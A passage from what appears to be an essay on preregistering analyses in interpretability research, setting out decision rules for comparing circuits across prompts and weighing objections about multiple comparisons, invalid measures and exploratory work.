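- If replacing the state has the same effect on both prompts but their features differ, both answers depend on the state. The difference in features only counts as different machinery if ablation shows that it affects the answer.
- If the features match but replacing the state has different effects, the model probably uses the same features differently, and the researcher should compare the connections between them.
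- If two circuits share few edges but each works on the other prompt, redundant paths are a more likely explanation than separate machinery.
- If only the distance is above its noise floor, the study has no evidence of different machinery.
- If replacing the state changes neither answer, the primary measure has failed. The study should then report no main conclusion, instead of promoting whichever other measure gave a clear result.

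The Dallas prompt is a poor choice for the final test because anyone planning the study will already know what Lindsey and colleagues found. Gelman and Loken similarly say that preregistering an analysis of public data means little when researchers already know the data well. It would be better to develop the measures on Dallas and then apply them to cities that nobody has studied this way.

### Objections

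Reporting a long list of results may leave readers without a clear answer. Testing many measures also requires more rewordings. With eight measures, a simple correction keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% by lowering the threshold for each one to 0.625%. A ranking among 20 pairs can't give a p-value below 5%, so the researcher would need at least 159 rewordings instead of 19. The researcher can avoid most of these problems by naming a primary measure, testing it alone at the 5% level, and using the others to help explain the result.

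Adding measures also doesn't help if they are invalid. One measure that Holmström and colleagues tested gave the same score, 0.03, to XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, which was trained mainly on English. Yet XGLM did much better in languages other than English, averaging 0.55 compared with OPT's 0.41. For models that scored highly on it, the measure used only the two directions with the most variance, which contained almost no information about a text's language. Giving such a measure the same weight as the others could make the overall conclusion worse.

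Researchers should exclude a measure only for reasons that don't depend on the result they hope for. For example, they could exclude pooled cosine for the Austin pair because the prompts differ in length, or exclude a measure that failed the positive control. They should still report the values of excluded measures. Without these rules, they could drop any measure that gave an inconvenient answer and find a reason afterwards.

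I think the strongest objection to choosing measures in advance is that good research often depends on exploring without a plan. Gelman and Loken say that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their projects, and that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. The same is probably true of much interpretability research, since researchers may not know which features to look for until they have examined a few circuits.

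But exploring doesn't rule out a later test. Gelman and Loken suggest following an exploratory study with a preregistered replication where new data are easy to collect. In their example, Nosek and colleagues found a large, statistically significant effect, then repeated the experiment with a fixed plan before publishing. Nosek and colleagues estimated that the replication had a more than 99% chance of success, but it failed, with a p-value of 0.59. New prompts are much easier to get than new human participants, so a researcher could explore with half of the states and save the other half for the test.

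Writing down predictions can also make it harder to mistake a failure for a success. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that a quick check of which vowels a filter removed would show how much the filter changed their comparisons, and that both would be greatest for Russian. The filter removed the most data from Russian, but Russian ranked fourth for the change in the comparisons. Across all 15 languages, the correlation between the check and the change was 0.12. Without the written prediction, they could easily have reported only the part about Russian that came true.
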